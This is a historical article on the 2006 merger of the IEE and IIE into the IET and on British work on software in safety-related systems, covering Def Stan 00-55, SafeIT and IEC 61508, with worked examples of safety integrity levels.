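# The Origins of the Institution of Engineering and Technology and Its Inherited Work on Safety-Related Systems

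## The 2006 merger that formed the IET

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) is a British professional body for engineers, with main offices in London and Stevenage. It took its present form on 31 March 2006, when the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE), founded in 1871, merged with the much younger Institution of Incorporated Engineers (IIE). It launched with more than 150,000 members, and the trade magazine Building Sustainable Design called it the largest professional society for engineers in Europe.

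From the late 1980s the IEE had also worked on computers and software whose failure could injure people. It worked with the British Computer Society (BCS), the professional body for computing, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. The IEE did some of this work as an institution, but individual members did other parts for the regulator or for standards committees, and it is easy to credit the IEE with their work too. The first step in telling the two apart is to establish what the IEE was and what a body of its kind has the power to do.

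### Two institutions and two grades of engineer

Major Frank Bolton and seven others founded the Society of Telegraph Engineers in Westminster on 17 May 1871. According to the IET's *A history of the Institution of Engineering and Technology*, telegraph engineers felt that the existing civil and mechanical institutions did not meet their needs. The name soon became too narrow to cover electric light and power, and in 1889 the society became the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE). It received a royal charter in 1921, and in 1924 the Privy Council allowed its full members to call themselves Chartered Electrical Engineers.

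The IEE later grew by absorbing the Institution of Electronic and Radio Engineers in 1988 and the Institution of Manufacturing Engineers in 1991. The IET's *A tale of two charters* recounts how the IEE had opposed the radio engineers' charter thirty years before the 1988 merger, arguing that it already covered radio itself. By 2005 the IEE had about 120,000 members, many of whom were not electrical engineers in the narrow sense.

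The Engineering Council, the national registration body, controls the titles under which British engineers register, and licenses institutions to assess their own members for them. The IEE registered Chartered Engineers. The IIE existed for Incorporated Engineers, who had traditionally qualified through an apprenticeship and part-time study, often at night school, rather than at university. The Engineering Council's *The History of the Incorporated Engineer* dates the formal split to 1970, when the profession's joint council decided that future Chartered Engineers would need a degree. In 1997 the requirements rose again, to a four-year master's degree for Chartered Engineers and a bachelor's degree for Incorporated Engineers. The word "incorporated" comes from company law. Most institutions for these engineers were companies limited by guarantee, without a royal charter, and the committee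 label for such bodies came to be used for their members.

The IEE had itself created one of those bodies. In 1965 it set up a separate institution for electrical and electronics technician engineers, as Incorporated Engineers were then known, so that they could run their own affairs. According to the IET's family tree of its predecessors, that institution merged with a society of radio technicians in 1990, and the combined body joined with two others in 1998 to form the IIE. The IIE gained its own charter in October 2001. The 2006 merger therefore brought back a group of engineers whom the IEE had organised outside its own membership four decades earlier.

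The IEE had already begun to remove this barrier by then. It had stopped tying full membership to the Chartered Engineer title. A year later, probably in 2003, its members voted by 18,074 to 1,165 to register Incorporated Engineers and Engineering Technicians as well, according to *IEE votes to accept IEngs and EngTechs*.

### What a chartered institution can and cannot do

A royal charter makes an institution a legal person and sets its purposes. The IET's *Royal Charter and Bye-laws* (2024) lists its purposes as promoting the advancement of science, engineering and technology and helping people exchange information about them. The institution may hold meetings, publish books and reports, make grants and enter into arrangements with other bodies. It may also give ministers non-binding advice.

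The institution has authority over its own members. Its board sets the standard for admission. Members must keep their skills up to date, follow a code of conduct and safeguard the public interest in matters of health and safety. After a hearing, the institution can suspend or expel a member who breaks the code.

The institution can discipline its members but not companies. If a member writes careless control software for a chemical plant, the institution can take away the membership, and the member may also lose the registered title. It has no power over the employer or a colleague who never joined, and it can't stop the plant from running the software. The HSE is responsible for inspection and enforcement. C. H. Wordingham, president of the IEE in 1917, had wanted a Royal Institution of British Electrical Engineers with an industrial council and a research body attached. That would have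 required an Act of Parliament, which the other engineering institutions would have opposed, and the IEE settled for the charter of 1921.

An institution's expertise and reputation can give it considerable influence. The society published the first edition of its Wiring Regulations in 1882 to prevent fires from electric lighting, and later extended them to all kinds of electric wiring, including in factories and ships. Anyone with enough standing can write such rules, but only a law, a contract or an insurer can make people follow them. The same is true of any safety guidance the IEE produced.

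### From three partners to two

The IEE tried and failed to merge with the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in the 1990s. In 2003 the two tried again, together with the IIE. Eureka's *Engineering institutions plan to combine* (2003) put their memberships at 130,000 for the IEE, 80,000 for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers and 40,000 for the IIE. The three presidents wrote to their councils that engineering was increasingly multidisciplinary, and that it made little sense for each institution to respond by broadening its scope alone. Mike Sterling of the IEE added that one body would be cheaper for members and have more influence with government. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, who had repeatedly asked the professional bodies to consolidate, welcomed the plan. In November, Times Higher Education's *Turbulent times as engineers plan unity* (2003) reported that the three still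 planned to form their joint body by 2005.

By March 2004 the IEE, IMechE and IIE had called off their merger. In a joint statement quoted in *IEE, IMechE and IIE decide not to merge*, they attributed this to differences in their ways of working and internal structures. They said a new institute would take so much effort and money that it would distract each of them from its own plans. They still described a single body as "a realistic ambition for the future".

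The IEE and the IIE carried on without the mechanical engineers. They invited the other British institutions to join the new body, either at the start or later, so they needed a name broad enough for whoever might accept. Electrical Review's *IIE and IEE propose ‘Institution of Engineering and Technology’* reported that further progress depended on securing such a name, and that the IIE's council had adopted a plan, which it never needed, for staying independent if the talks failed. When a draft prospectus came before that council, 43 of the 44 eligible members accepted it, though Electrical and Mechanical Contractor noted concern among them about how much say the IIE's senior people would have in governing the new institution.

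### The ballots of 2005

The members voted in September 2005. The figures below come from the results in Drives & Controls' *Farewell IEE and IIE* (2005) and some simple multiplication.

| | IEE | IIE |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Turnout | about 20% | about 23% |
| Votes cast | about 24,000 | about 9,200 |
| Share of votes in favour | 73.5% | 95.7% |
| Votes in favour | about 17,600 | about 8,800 |
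| Votes in favour as a share of all members | about 15% | about 22% |

Roughly one IEE member in seven voted for the merger. FE News' *Industry Training Accreditation to Improve Through Popular Move* wrongly reported that 73.5% of all 120,000 members voted in favour, which would be 88,200 people, five times the real number. The shares in the bottom row probably understate support among eligible voters, because the plan was to ballot the "full corporate memberships", and the totals are likely to include students and others outside that group. The views of those who did not vote are unknown.

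Under the present charter, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting. If the same threshold applied in 2005, the IEE vote still cleared it by about seven percentage points, and the IIE vote cleared it easily.

### The case for merging, and the members who voted no

John O'Reilly, president of the IEE by the time of the vote, argued that engineering was becoming "increasingly interdisciplinary and global" and that institutions should reflect how their members worked. Lord Trefgarne of the IIE thought the profession "fragmented and undervalued" and wanted one body for the whole technical team, whatever each person's status. A year earlier, O'Reilly's predecessor, Sir David Brown, had made a similar case in a letter to IEE members. In the letter, quoted in Drives & Controls' *IEE + IIE = IET?*, Brown promised better service to members, easier recruitment and more influence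 with governments.

The IIE had a more pressing reason to merge, which its president did not dwell on. The number of registered Incorporated Engineers fell by a quarter between 1997 and 2007, and the Engineering Council's history describes the IIE as struggling with this decline when it accepted the IEE's offer. This may help explain why its members were so much keener on the merger. Safety engineering was not part of any of these arguments or a motive for the merger, though the IET inherited whatever the IEE had built up in that field.

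About 6,400 IEE members voted against the merger. The trade press reported the size of the opposition and published the presidents' explanations, but printed almost nothing about the opponents' reasons. John Corcoran, a former IIE council member who supported the plan, came closest to explaining the opposition in a letter to Electrical and Mechanical Contractor. He complained that the word "merger" was misleading because members had approved an entirely new institution. He thought the word had probably cost the plan some votes.

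That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the earlier vote on registering Incorporated Engineers, only 1,165 IEE members were opposed, while more than five times as many opposed the merger. Most of the 2005 objectors therefore either had not minded enough to vote the first time or were content for the IEE to register Incorporated Engineers and disliked something else about the plan. That other objection could have been to the cost, the loss of the old name or the terms of the deal, but the vote counts do not show which.

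Years later, a complaint came from the other side when John Mann, an Incorporated Engineer who had supported the merger, wrote on the IET's forum that the IIE "used to fight for the Incorporated Engineer", implying that the IET did not. He was posting in a thread Miller had started, titled *Time to Knock IEng on the Head*. The IET's record looks better than that in the registration figures. New registrations of Incorporated Engineers were 80% higher in 2010 than in 2007, and in 2010 the IET overtook every other institution in recruiting them. Even so, the total was just under 900, when more than 2,000 a year had been normal in the 1980s and early 1990s.

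Despite Corcoran's point about a new institution, the IET is legally the IEE, enlarged and renamed. The London Gazette (2005) carried a notice on 17 October that the IEE had petitioned for a supplemental charter to unite it with the IIE under the new name, with objections due by 30 November. The Privy Council gave its approval on 14 December. The IET's charter is still the IEE's 1921 charter, as amended. Its first article joins the members of the IEE and everyone who belonged to the IIE on 31 March 2006 into one corporate body with the new name. Because the IEE never dissolved, its existing publications and agreements needed no new owner.

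### Safety-related systems and the trouble with software

The safety work among that inheritance rests on a handful of ideas, and a storage tank is enough to explain them.

Suppose a pipeline fills a tank with petrol, and a computer reads the level and adjusts the inlet valve. If the computer goes wrong, the tank overflows and the petrol may catch fire. Engineers therefore add a separate overfill trip, with a sensor near the top of the tank, its own small computer, and a valve that shuts off the flow when the petrol reaches the sensor. Safety can depend on either computer. The IET's *Computer Based Safety-Critical Systems* (2009), a short guide for the public, draws the same distinction between computers that control a process and computers that protect people when the process gets out of control.

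The trip is a safety-related system because the risk of a fire stays tolerable only if the trip works. Functional safety is the part of the site's safety that depends on systems like this acting correctly at the right time. An earth bank around the tank also protects people, but it isn't part of functional safety because it performs no action. Because the trip runs on a computer, engineers call the whole chain, from the sensor through the software to the valve, a programmable electronic system (PES).

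A trip can fail because a part of it wears out or breaks, such as a sensor that corrodes and sticks. This is a random hardware failure. Nobody knows when a particular sensor will stick, but records from thousands of them yield a rate, which engineers can use to calculate the chance of failure. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a sensor has failed when the petrol arrives, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that two sensors that fail independently have both failed.

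Now suppose the sensor sends a reading of zero when its cable breaks, and the programmer did not think of this. The program treats zero as an empty tank and leaves the valve open. The mistake was present at installation and did not come from wear in the computer. Every copy of the program contains it, so a second computer running the same code would leave the valve open too. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in specification, design or maintenance. All software faults are of this kind. The arithmetic for the two sensors does not work here, because the two computers do not fail independently.

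Testing cannot be relied on to find every mistake in a program, because there are too many cases to try. If the sensor can send 4,096 different values and the program's behaviour depends on the last ten readings, there are about 10^36 possible sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take some 10^22 years. Testers also cannot safely assume that the program will work in the cases between those they have tested. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program's output can jump between one input and the next, so a correct answer for one input proves little about the inputs next to it.

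Testers can run a sample of cases. If a program passes *n* realistic, independent tests without a failure, its chance of failing on a given demand is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the trip must pass about 30,000 tests in a row. A good simulator could run that many, but a claim of one in a billion would take three billion tests, which is much harder. After any change to the code, the count must start again. Realistic tests are also hard to design, because they must include broken cables as often as cables really break, and the programmer's mistake was not thinking of broken cables.

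Testing therefore has to be combined with other evidence about how people specified, designed and checked the software, and whether they were competent to do so. The IEE's joint study with the BCS, the international standard IEC 61508 and the later guidance on competence are all attempts to define what that evidence should be.

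## The IEE and BCS study of software in safety-related systems

The HSE published guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987, but Britain still had no general standard for the software in them. The BBC's *Electric Avenue*, a television series on computing, warned that computer failures might already have killed people. Its contributors included Martyn Thomas, who chaired the BCS's group on safety-critical systems and had co-founded Praxis, a software company known for its mathematical methods.

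*Software in Safety-Related Systems*, a joint report by the IEE and the BCS, is usually dated 1989. The report is now hard to obtain, and catalogues and abstracts do not show who commissioned or wrote it, or what it recommended on standards, certification, methods and training. The closest substitutes are a 1988 conference paper and a 1992 book, but it isn't certain that either was part of the same project.

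*Software in Safety-Related Systems*, edited by Wichmann (1992), has the same title as the report. The 302-page book, which Wiley published in May 1992, discusses how to develop software on which lives depend, reviews the latest tools and techniques of the time, and adds guidance material, including the Ministry of Defence's standard 00-55. A library catalogue lists the BCS, but not the IEE, as corporate author. The shared title makes it likely that the book grew out of the joint report. Even so, the book is poor evidence of what the two institutions recommended in 1989, because at least some of it is probably newer than the report. The ministry did not issue the interim version of 00-55 until 1991.

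### Malcolm's survey of 1988

*Software in safety related systems* (Malcolm, 1988), presented at an IEE colloquium in London, described a study of how regulators in different industries dealt with software and where their practice was heading, with the aim of finding a basis for proposing improvements. Malcolm paid particular attention to certification, in which an independent body examines and approves a product, and also summarised the position on liability and insurance. The IEE had no power to discipline companies, but insurers and courts can put pressure on them.

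Malcolm favoured "harmonising existing practice", with new software-specific standards where appropriate, though this approach was still under investigation at the time. The aviation and nuclear regulators, for example, might keep their own procedures but make their demands more alike, so that a company selling similar controllers to both could reuse much of its evidence. But regulators can only harmonise the practice they already have, which does not help much if none of them knows how to judge a program. This is presumably why Malcolm left room for new standards.

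Malcolm's survey may well have been the joint IEE and BCS study, then in progress. The title, date and venue all fit, but the link is unproven. The abstract mentions neither a sponsor nor the BCS, and being presented at an IEE colloquium does not show that the IEE owned the work. In his 1990 talk *SafeIT*, for example, Bloomfield spoke at another IEE colloquium about a document that belonged to the government.

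### Certificates and licences

Engineers and officials had three broad options for controlling this kind of software: certifying the product, licensing the people who wrote it, or requiring a mathematical proof that the program was correct.

Certification already existed in the industries where an accident would be worst. In *Certification of safety-critical systems* (1989), John Cullyer, an engineering professor at Warwick, gave the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate and the Civil Aviation Authority as examples. He wrote that legislatures and the public had decided that some uses of electronics were so critical to human life that regulators must monitor the designs. Certification is attractive because the examiner is independent of the supplier and can keep an unsafe product out of use.

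An examiner needs a formal specification to check software against, and producing one after the code has been written can be expensive. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) discusses one example at length, the software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a programmable primary protection system, which has to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code for this system without a formal specification when the inspectorate decided that the software needed formal verification. From January 1989 to 1993, a team that grew to more than 80 people translated the specification documents into mathematics by hand and compared the code with them, using a tool that analyses programs without running them. The work cost £7 million. Nuclear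 Electric reviewed the exercise, attributed the high cost largely to the hand translation, and concluded that designers should plan for such a review from the start wherever possible.

Certification can also make customers wary of offering good evidence. Thomas attended a later meeting of the air traffic service NATS where someone objected to giving the Civil Aviation Authority formal proofs, because the regulator might then always ask for them.

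Licensing would regulate the engineers themselves. The argument for it is that no rulebook lists every hazard, and a competent engineer may think of one the rules omit, such as a broken sensor cable. An engineer who could lose a licence also has a reason to refuse when an employer wants to release software too early. But a licence is not evidence about any particular program, and good engineers make mistakes. Only Parliament could have made a licence compulsory.

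Relying on expert individuals has another weakness, which Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, called the "guru effect". Companies with poor methods depend on a few exceptional programmers who can make those methods work. Managers then ask for advice on adopting better methods from these programmers, who have little reason to recommend anything that would make them less special. Peter Amey, who worked at Praxis, was explaining why companies resisted formal methods, not discussing licensing, but a licensing scheme run by established experts could have the same problem.

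The IEE adopted milder measures than licensing. In 1992 it issued a Professional Brief on safety-related systems, and the Engineering Council published a code of practice on engineers and risk. In the early 1990s the IEE also drafted a policy on the education of safety-critical systems engineers, and the BCS included safety-critical software staff in its career structure for industry. The later competence guidelines were also milder than licensing.

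### Proof, and draft Defence Standard 00-55

A formal method begins with a specification written in mathematics. Take the overfill trip on the petrol tank again. Let *r* be the sensor's reading and *L* the reading at which the flow must stop, and suppose that a working sensor never sends zero. The specification might be:

if *r* ≥ *L* or *r* = 0, then the valve is closed.

Suppose the program closes the valve when *r* ≥ *L* and leaves it open otherwise. To prove the program correct, an engineer must show that the specification holds in both cases, which together cover every possible reading. It holds when *r* ≥ *L*, but when *r* = 0 the program leaves the valve open, so the proof fails and the engineer finds the fault before anyone has run the program.

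The weak point is the specification. If its author also forgot about broken cables, it would cover only *r* ≥ *L*. The program would then pass the proof and the tank would still overflow. Supporters of formal methods reply that writing the specification exposes many such gaps. When Praxis was bidding to build an information system for London's air traffic controllers, it wrote a formal specification first. According to Jones and Thomas, this led to more than 100 requests to the customer for clarification.

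The Ministry of Defence wanted to make these methods compulsory for its suppliers. Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traced the origins of two standards to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s. Standard 00-55 dealt with buying safety-critical software, and 00-56 with analysing hazards and classifying systems by how much safety depended on them. Geary, in *Safety Management*, dated the start of work on 00-56 itself to early 1989 and wrote that it drew on a large defence contractor's existing procedures.

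Tim Sainsbury, a defence minister, told MPs on 11 April 1989 that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft of 00-55 that the Ministry of Defence issued for comment in May proposed that suppliers should formally specify and verify all safety-critical software.

Sean Matthews, a researcher at Edinburgh University, saw a copy at the end of June and listed its main rules from memory in RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum on the dangers of computers. Programmers could not use assembly language or optimising compilers. The software had to run on one processor, and only a regular clock could generate interrupts, the signals that make a computer break off one task to deal with another. Suppliers had to submit any formal proof in machine-readable form so that someone else could check it. Restrictions like these make a program's behaviour easier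 to analyse, but Matthews thought them impractical. Without interrupts a program has to keep checking each input in turn, and he did not believe anyone would build an aircraft's flight controls that way.

Matthews thought it excellent that suppliers would have to specify all code formally, and hoped the ideas would spread to civilian industry. But he complained that the ministry was moving "too fast and too soon", and warned that a failed attempt to impose proof could discredit the technique. He also noted that suppliers did not have to verify the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, or the processor that runs them, although a fault in either can make a correct program go wrong.

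Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. Amey remembered a launch event for the interim standard at which industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work", without suggesting what to do instead. Too few people understood the mathematics, though Jones and Thomas report that computer science graduates at Praxis could begin to read a formal specification after only five days of teaching. Learning to write a good one took longer and required project work alongside experienced people.

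The ministry issued 00-55 as an interim standard in 1991 and made it mandatory for SHOLIS, a system built by Praxis that determines whether a helicopter can safely carry out a manoeuvre on a particular ship in the prevailing wind and sea. According to Amey, the engineers removed more errors per hour of work by proof than by traditional activities such as testing units of code separately, and nobody reported a software error in sea trials or early use. A few problems appeared late. The system had to keep working while its circuit boards were replaced, but the formal specification didn't include this requirement, so no proof could cover it. SHOLIS shows that a capable company could follow the standard at a bearable cost. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened at a company with no experience of formal methods, and much of the favourable evidence comes from people at Praxis, which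 sold this kind of work.

Outsiders were more cautious about formal methods. Two academic researchers analysed the code and records of Praxis's air traffic system and concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable software. Bowen and Stavridou (1992) surveyed the use of formal methods in industry and their treatment in standards, including the problems of applying them to large systems. A version of the survey appeared in 1993 in the *Software Engineering Journal*, which the IEE and BCS published jointly, and won an IEE prize the next year. The publication and the prize did not amount to a verdict on formal methods by either institution.

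The full version of 00-55, issued in 1997, kept the requirement for formal methods. The ministry declared the standard obsolete in April 2005, expecting 00-56 to provide the guidance on software instead, but this arrangement did not work as expected. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) explains the decision to bring the standard back and notes that it had remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

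### SafeIT and the research programme

The civil departments moved more slowly than the defence ministry and preferred a framework to a mandate. An interdepartmental committee on software engineering had a working group on safety-related software, whose secretariat was shared by the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) and the HSE. In late 1989, according to Hansard, a trade minister, Eric Forth, told MPs that he knew of no case in which shortcomings in software inspection had endangered the public. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a systematic fault can be hard to identify after an accident and an official may have no good way of finding such cases.

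The committee launched a consultation document, SafeIT, on 8 June 1990 and invited comments until 30 September. As Forth explained in Hansard, SafeIT proposed a general framework from which each industry would develop its own standards. The drafts of 00-55 and 00-56 were examples of industry standards that should fit inside it. The framework was to come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which was already drafting an international standard. The committee also urged British companies to help write international and European standards.

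This resembles Malcolm's proposal in treating the differences between industries as something to reconcile, but Malcolm wanted to bring existing practices together, while the committee wanted a common framework first and industry standards afterwards. Malcolm's survey and the joint report both came before SafeIT, and officials may have read them. However, Forth's answers mention neither the IEE nor the BCS, so only the order of events suggests that either document influenced SafeIT.

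The evidence of contact between the defence ministry and the IEC is much better. According to Hansard, Sainsbury told MPs on 28 April 1989 that defence officials were consulting Britain's representatives on the IEC's working group so that the two standards would have as much in common as possible. He said the ministry had begun 00-55 first because it had no adequate standard to adopt.

The DTI then offered £9 million and the Science and Engineering Research Council £3 million for a research programme on safety-critical systems. According to *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* (1991), applicants had to form partnerships of at least three independent organisations, two of them from industry, and the work was grouped under technologies, human factors and unification. The article suggests that concern in publications and at conferences had "perhaps" influenced the funders. The IEE and BCS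 contributed to that concern, but so did many others in Europe and the United States, and nothing links the programme specifically to the joint report.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club

The IEE and BCS had a documented role in only one part of the government's response, the founding of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The Club still exists as a network for engineers, researchers and regulators to share knowledge about such systems. In *View From The Desk* (2022), its early managers Tom Anderson and Joan Atkinson recounted how it began, but they admitted that their memoir was informal and that they had forgotten a good deal.

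Anderson ran the Centre for Software Reliability at Newcastle University. The centre and its sister centre at City University had grown out of a national group formed in the early 1980s. In 1984 that group had started a club on software reliability, and more than 100 people attended its first meeting. When the DTI and the research council invited proposals for reducing the risks of computers in safety applications, the Newcastle centre proposed an upgraded version of the club. Robin Bloomfield, who had given the IEE talk on SafeIT, wrote long sections of the bid, which won after a competitive presentation.

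The funders formally awarded the contract to the BCS, on behalf of itself and the IEE. The plan came from Newcastle, and the centre there received all the money and did all the work. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes the arrangement similarly in its history, with the DTI and the research council as sponsors and the two institutions as supporters. The two national professional bodies presumably gave the scheme a standing that a university centre lacked.

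The Club first met in July 1991, during a DTI conference in Manchester. So many people came that the organisers moved the session from a small room to the main auditorium. The attendance of 256 remained the Club's record, though it probably overstates the initial demand, since the delegates were already at the conference. The Club's later membership is a better measure. The public funders reduced their support over three years, after which the Club had to fund itself, and by January 1995 it had about 2,500 members.

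By then the joint report's successor was one of several books on safety-related software. Whitty's (1995) review of *Software in Safety-Related Systems* covered Wichmann's book together with a new journal and four more recent books, all edited by Anderson and Felix Redmill, the Club's first coordinator.

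## British work on IEC 61508

When SafeIT was published in 1990, the international framework it depended on was still a draft. Ron Bell, an engineer at the HSE, had taken a leading part in the IEC's work on the framework since 1985, and the HSE had been interested in the subject even before then.

### From a booklet to an international standard

In 1981 the HSE issued *Microprocessors in Industry*, a booklet on how computer control would change the usual approach to industrial safety. In August 1984 it consulted on three draft guidance documents (Bell, 1986, *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems in Safety Related Applications*). The guidelines were published in June 1987, according to *Safety related programmable electronic systems* (Bell, Clark and Pearson, 1988).

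The guidelines set out six steps for a designer: analyse the hazards, identify the safety-related systems, decide what level of integrity they need, design them to that level, analyse the design, and check that it reaches the level. For software, they provided sixteen checklists with more than 100 questions. *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, by Brazendale and Lloyd, reprinted one of these checklists. One question was whether the specification gave the expected range of each input and the action to take on values outside it. A programmer answering that for the petrol tank's overfill trip might well have thought of the broken cable.

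A designer cannot tell from a checklist how much care is enough, so the HSE commissioned research, which found that British industry's knowledge of suitable techniques was patchy. The HSE also proposed a set of integrity levels for software, each with its own methods. John Brazendale of the HSE and his co-author had not yet decided between three levels and four, and their level 1 was the most demanding. The IEC's draft had four levels, with level 4 the most demanding.

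The IEC had set up a task group in September 1985, chaired by Bell, to find out whether an international standard was feasible. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, attributed the IEC's work to feedback on the 1987 guidelines. That feedback cannot fully explain the work, because the task group started almost two years before the guidelines came out. Reactions to the 1984 drafts more likely prompted it, and the later feedback probably strengthened the case.

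Two working groups then wrote the standard, one for whole systems and the other for software. Bell chaired one of them. By June 1990 the draft was complete enough for Bell and Smith (1990) to present it at an American conference in *An overview of IEC draft standard*. It already contained integrity levels and the "safety lifecycle", a sequence of tasks from the first concept of a plant until its safety systems go out of use.

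The drafts were numbered IEC 1508. The IEC planned to send all seven parts to its national committees in July 1995, with comments due by 15 November. Brazendale expected publication in two batches, in late 1996 and late 1997, but both were late. Wilson and Black (1997) were still describing a draft in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*.

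The IEC's own records show that it published the first parts of IEC 61508 in 1998, not in 1997 as some later writers, including Ladkin (2008), state. The title page of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), is dated December 1998, and an introduction to the series by the IEC (2005) lists Parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 as 1998 and Parts 2, 6 and 7 as 2000. The general and software requirements therefore came out well over a year before Part 2, on hardware and systems, which the IEC published on 18 May 2000.

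### Who contributed what

The HSE's share is the easiest to document. Bell joined it in 1976 and headed its electrical and control systems group from 1992 to 2006, according to the career summary from his own firm, Ron Bell Consulting. The ILO Encyclopaedia's author note, *Bell, Ron*, confirms that he chaired an IEC working group on functional safety. His colleagues explained the drafts to chemical engineers at successive conferences.

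The IEC's members are national committees, and these, rather than a chairman, speak for their countries and decide whether to accept a standard. A committee of the British Standards Institution (BSI) supplies the British view, and BSI's *GEL/65/1* describes that committee's present duties. Other organisations nominate people to it, including the 61508 Association, an industry group, as the Association's *Standards Development* mentions.

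There is no known record of a formal IEE submission on the standard, or of any comments the IEE may have made through the British committee in 1995. The IEE did help the HSE's engineers present their work. It published the 1988 conference paper by Bell and his colleagues, and Bell's paper *IEC 61508* (1999) introduced the finished standard at an IEE colloquium on major accident hazards. From 1991 Bell also lectured on a residential course on safety-critical systems, now an IET course, and he later chaired it. He is a Fellow of the IET and presumably belonged to the IEE at the time, but he worked on the standard as an HSE official and an IEC chairman.

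Much of the content came from abroad. Germany had a draft standard, VDE 0801, which the inspection body TÜV was already using to certify industrial controllers. Brazendale acknowledged that Part 2 of the IEC draft resembled the hardware sections of VDE 0801. American chemical engineers had devised a matrix for choosing an integrity level from the severity and likelihood of an accident, and the IEC draft allowed such methods. The Instrument Society of America (ISA) was writing a similar standard for process plants. Bell's co-author Smith worked for the Californian company Triplex.

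exida, an American company that certifies products, credits the ISA committee and VDE 0801 with much of the input and the HSE with "some influence". This is a useful corrective to the British accounts, most of which HSE staff wrote, but it probably undersells the HSE, whose 1987 guidelines already had the sequence of hazard analysis, target and design on which the standard rests. The ISA influence is also hard to separate out, since the American and international drafts developed side by side.

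### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The method starts with the dangerous events possible at the plant, such as the petrol tank overflowing. For each one, engineers work out how it could happen, how often, and how bad the consequences would be. They also have to decide what frequency is tolerable. The standard does not set that figure, because how safe a plant must be is a matter for the law.

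Suppose the computer that controls the tank's filling goes wrong once in 10 years, and each time the tank will overflow unless the trip acts. Engineers call such an occasion a demand on the trip. Suppose also that the operator can tolerate an overflow once in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail on only a small fraction of demands:

probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate ÷ demand rate = (1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002.

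The trip must work on at least 499 out of 500 demands. The standard divides such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and uses a separate scale for systems that must act often or continuously, such as a car's brakes.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
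| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

A target of 0.002 falls in SIL 2, but the designer still has to meet the 0.002 because the band is wide. A trip that only just qualified for SIL 2, at 0.01, would let the tank overflow once in 1,000 years, five times as often as the target allows.

Other protection can lower the target. If a mechanical float valve that shared nothing with the trip stopped nine overflows in ten, the trip would face a real demand only once in 100 years. It would then be allowed to fail on one demand in 50, which is SIL 1. Under the 1995 draft, designers could add up the contributions of two electronic protection systems only if the systems differed in function and technology, were separate from each other, and shared no vulnerable parts or maintenance procedures. Otherwise the designers had to show that a joint failure was very unlikely.

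The draft also limited how reliable anyone could claim an ordinary control system was. Unless its makers had followed the standard, nobody could assume that it would cause a demand less often than once in 10 years, the figure in the example.

### Designing the trip

Random failures come next, and here the designer can calculate. Say that the chain of sensor, computer and valve suffers a hidden dangerous failure once in 50 years, a rate of 0.02 a year, and that staff find such failures only when they test the trip. With one test a year, a failure lies undiscovered for six months on average. The probability that the trip is out of action when the petrol arrives is

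0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01,

which is five times the target. Testing every ten weeks would bring it down to about 0.002, with no margin.

A second complete chain does better. If either chain can stop the flow and they fail independently, the probability that both are out of action, averaged over the year, is about (0.02 × 1)² ÷ 3, or 0.00013. But they will not be fully independent. If one failure in ten disables both chains, for example because the same fumes corrode both sensors, this adds 0.001, bringing the total to about 0.0011. This total meets the target, but about nine-tenths of it comes from shared failures, so a third identical chain would hardly help.

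The draft also offered ready-made designs. For SIL 2, it accepted a single computer if its self-checks caught a high proportion of faults and staff tested it every six months. Two computers without self-checks needed a test every two months, while two with thorough self-checks needed one only every three years.

These calculations do not cover systematic failures, such as the programmer's mistake about the broken cable. The standard grades techniques for dealing with those failures by SIL. The 1995 draft recommended formal methods at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommended them at SIL 4. It also highly recommended less mathematical "semi-formal" methods from SIL 2 upwards, and dividing the program into modules at every SIL. A developer who chose other techniques had to justify them in detail. This approach was much more flexible than the draft of Defence Standard 00-55.

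### The HSE's 34 incidents

The lifecycle covers much more than testing because many faults exist before anyone writes a program, and people introduce others after the plant starts up. The HSE's main evidence for this was an analysis of 34 control-system incidents, published in 1995 as *Out of Control*. Brazendale gave the results as percentages, which convert back into whole incidents.

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
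|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

Brazendale and Lloyd retold the story of an older accident in which the specification was at fault. The programmers of a chemical reactor's control system had been told to make it leave all the controls unchanged if an alarm sounded. One day an alarm for low gearbox oil sounded just after reactant had gone into the vessel. The computer, as instructed, held the cooling water at its low setting while the operators investigated the alarm, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

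Systematic failures need not involve software. In one of the 34 incidents, a gas valve at a chemical plant opened by itself because someone had left out an earth connection on a circuit board, and the board responded to messages meant for another one. The fault had been there for six years before the right combination of conditions triggered it.

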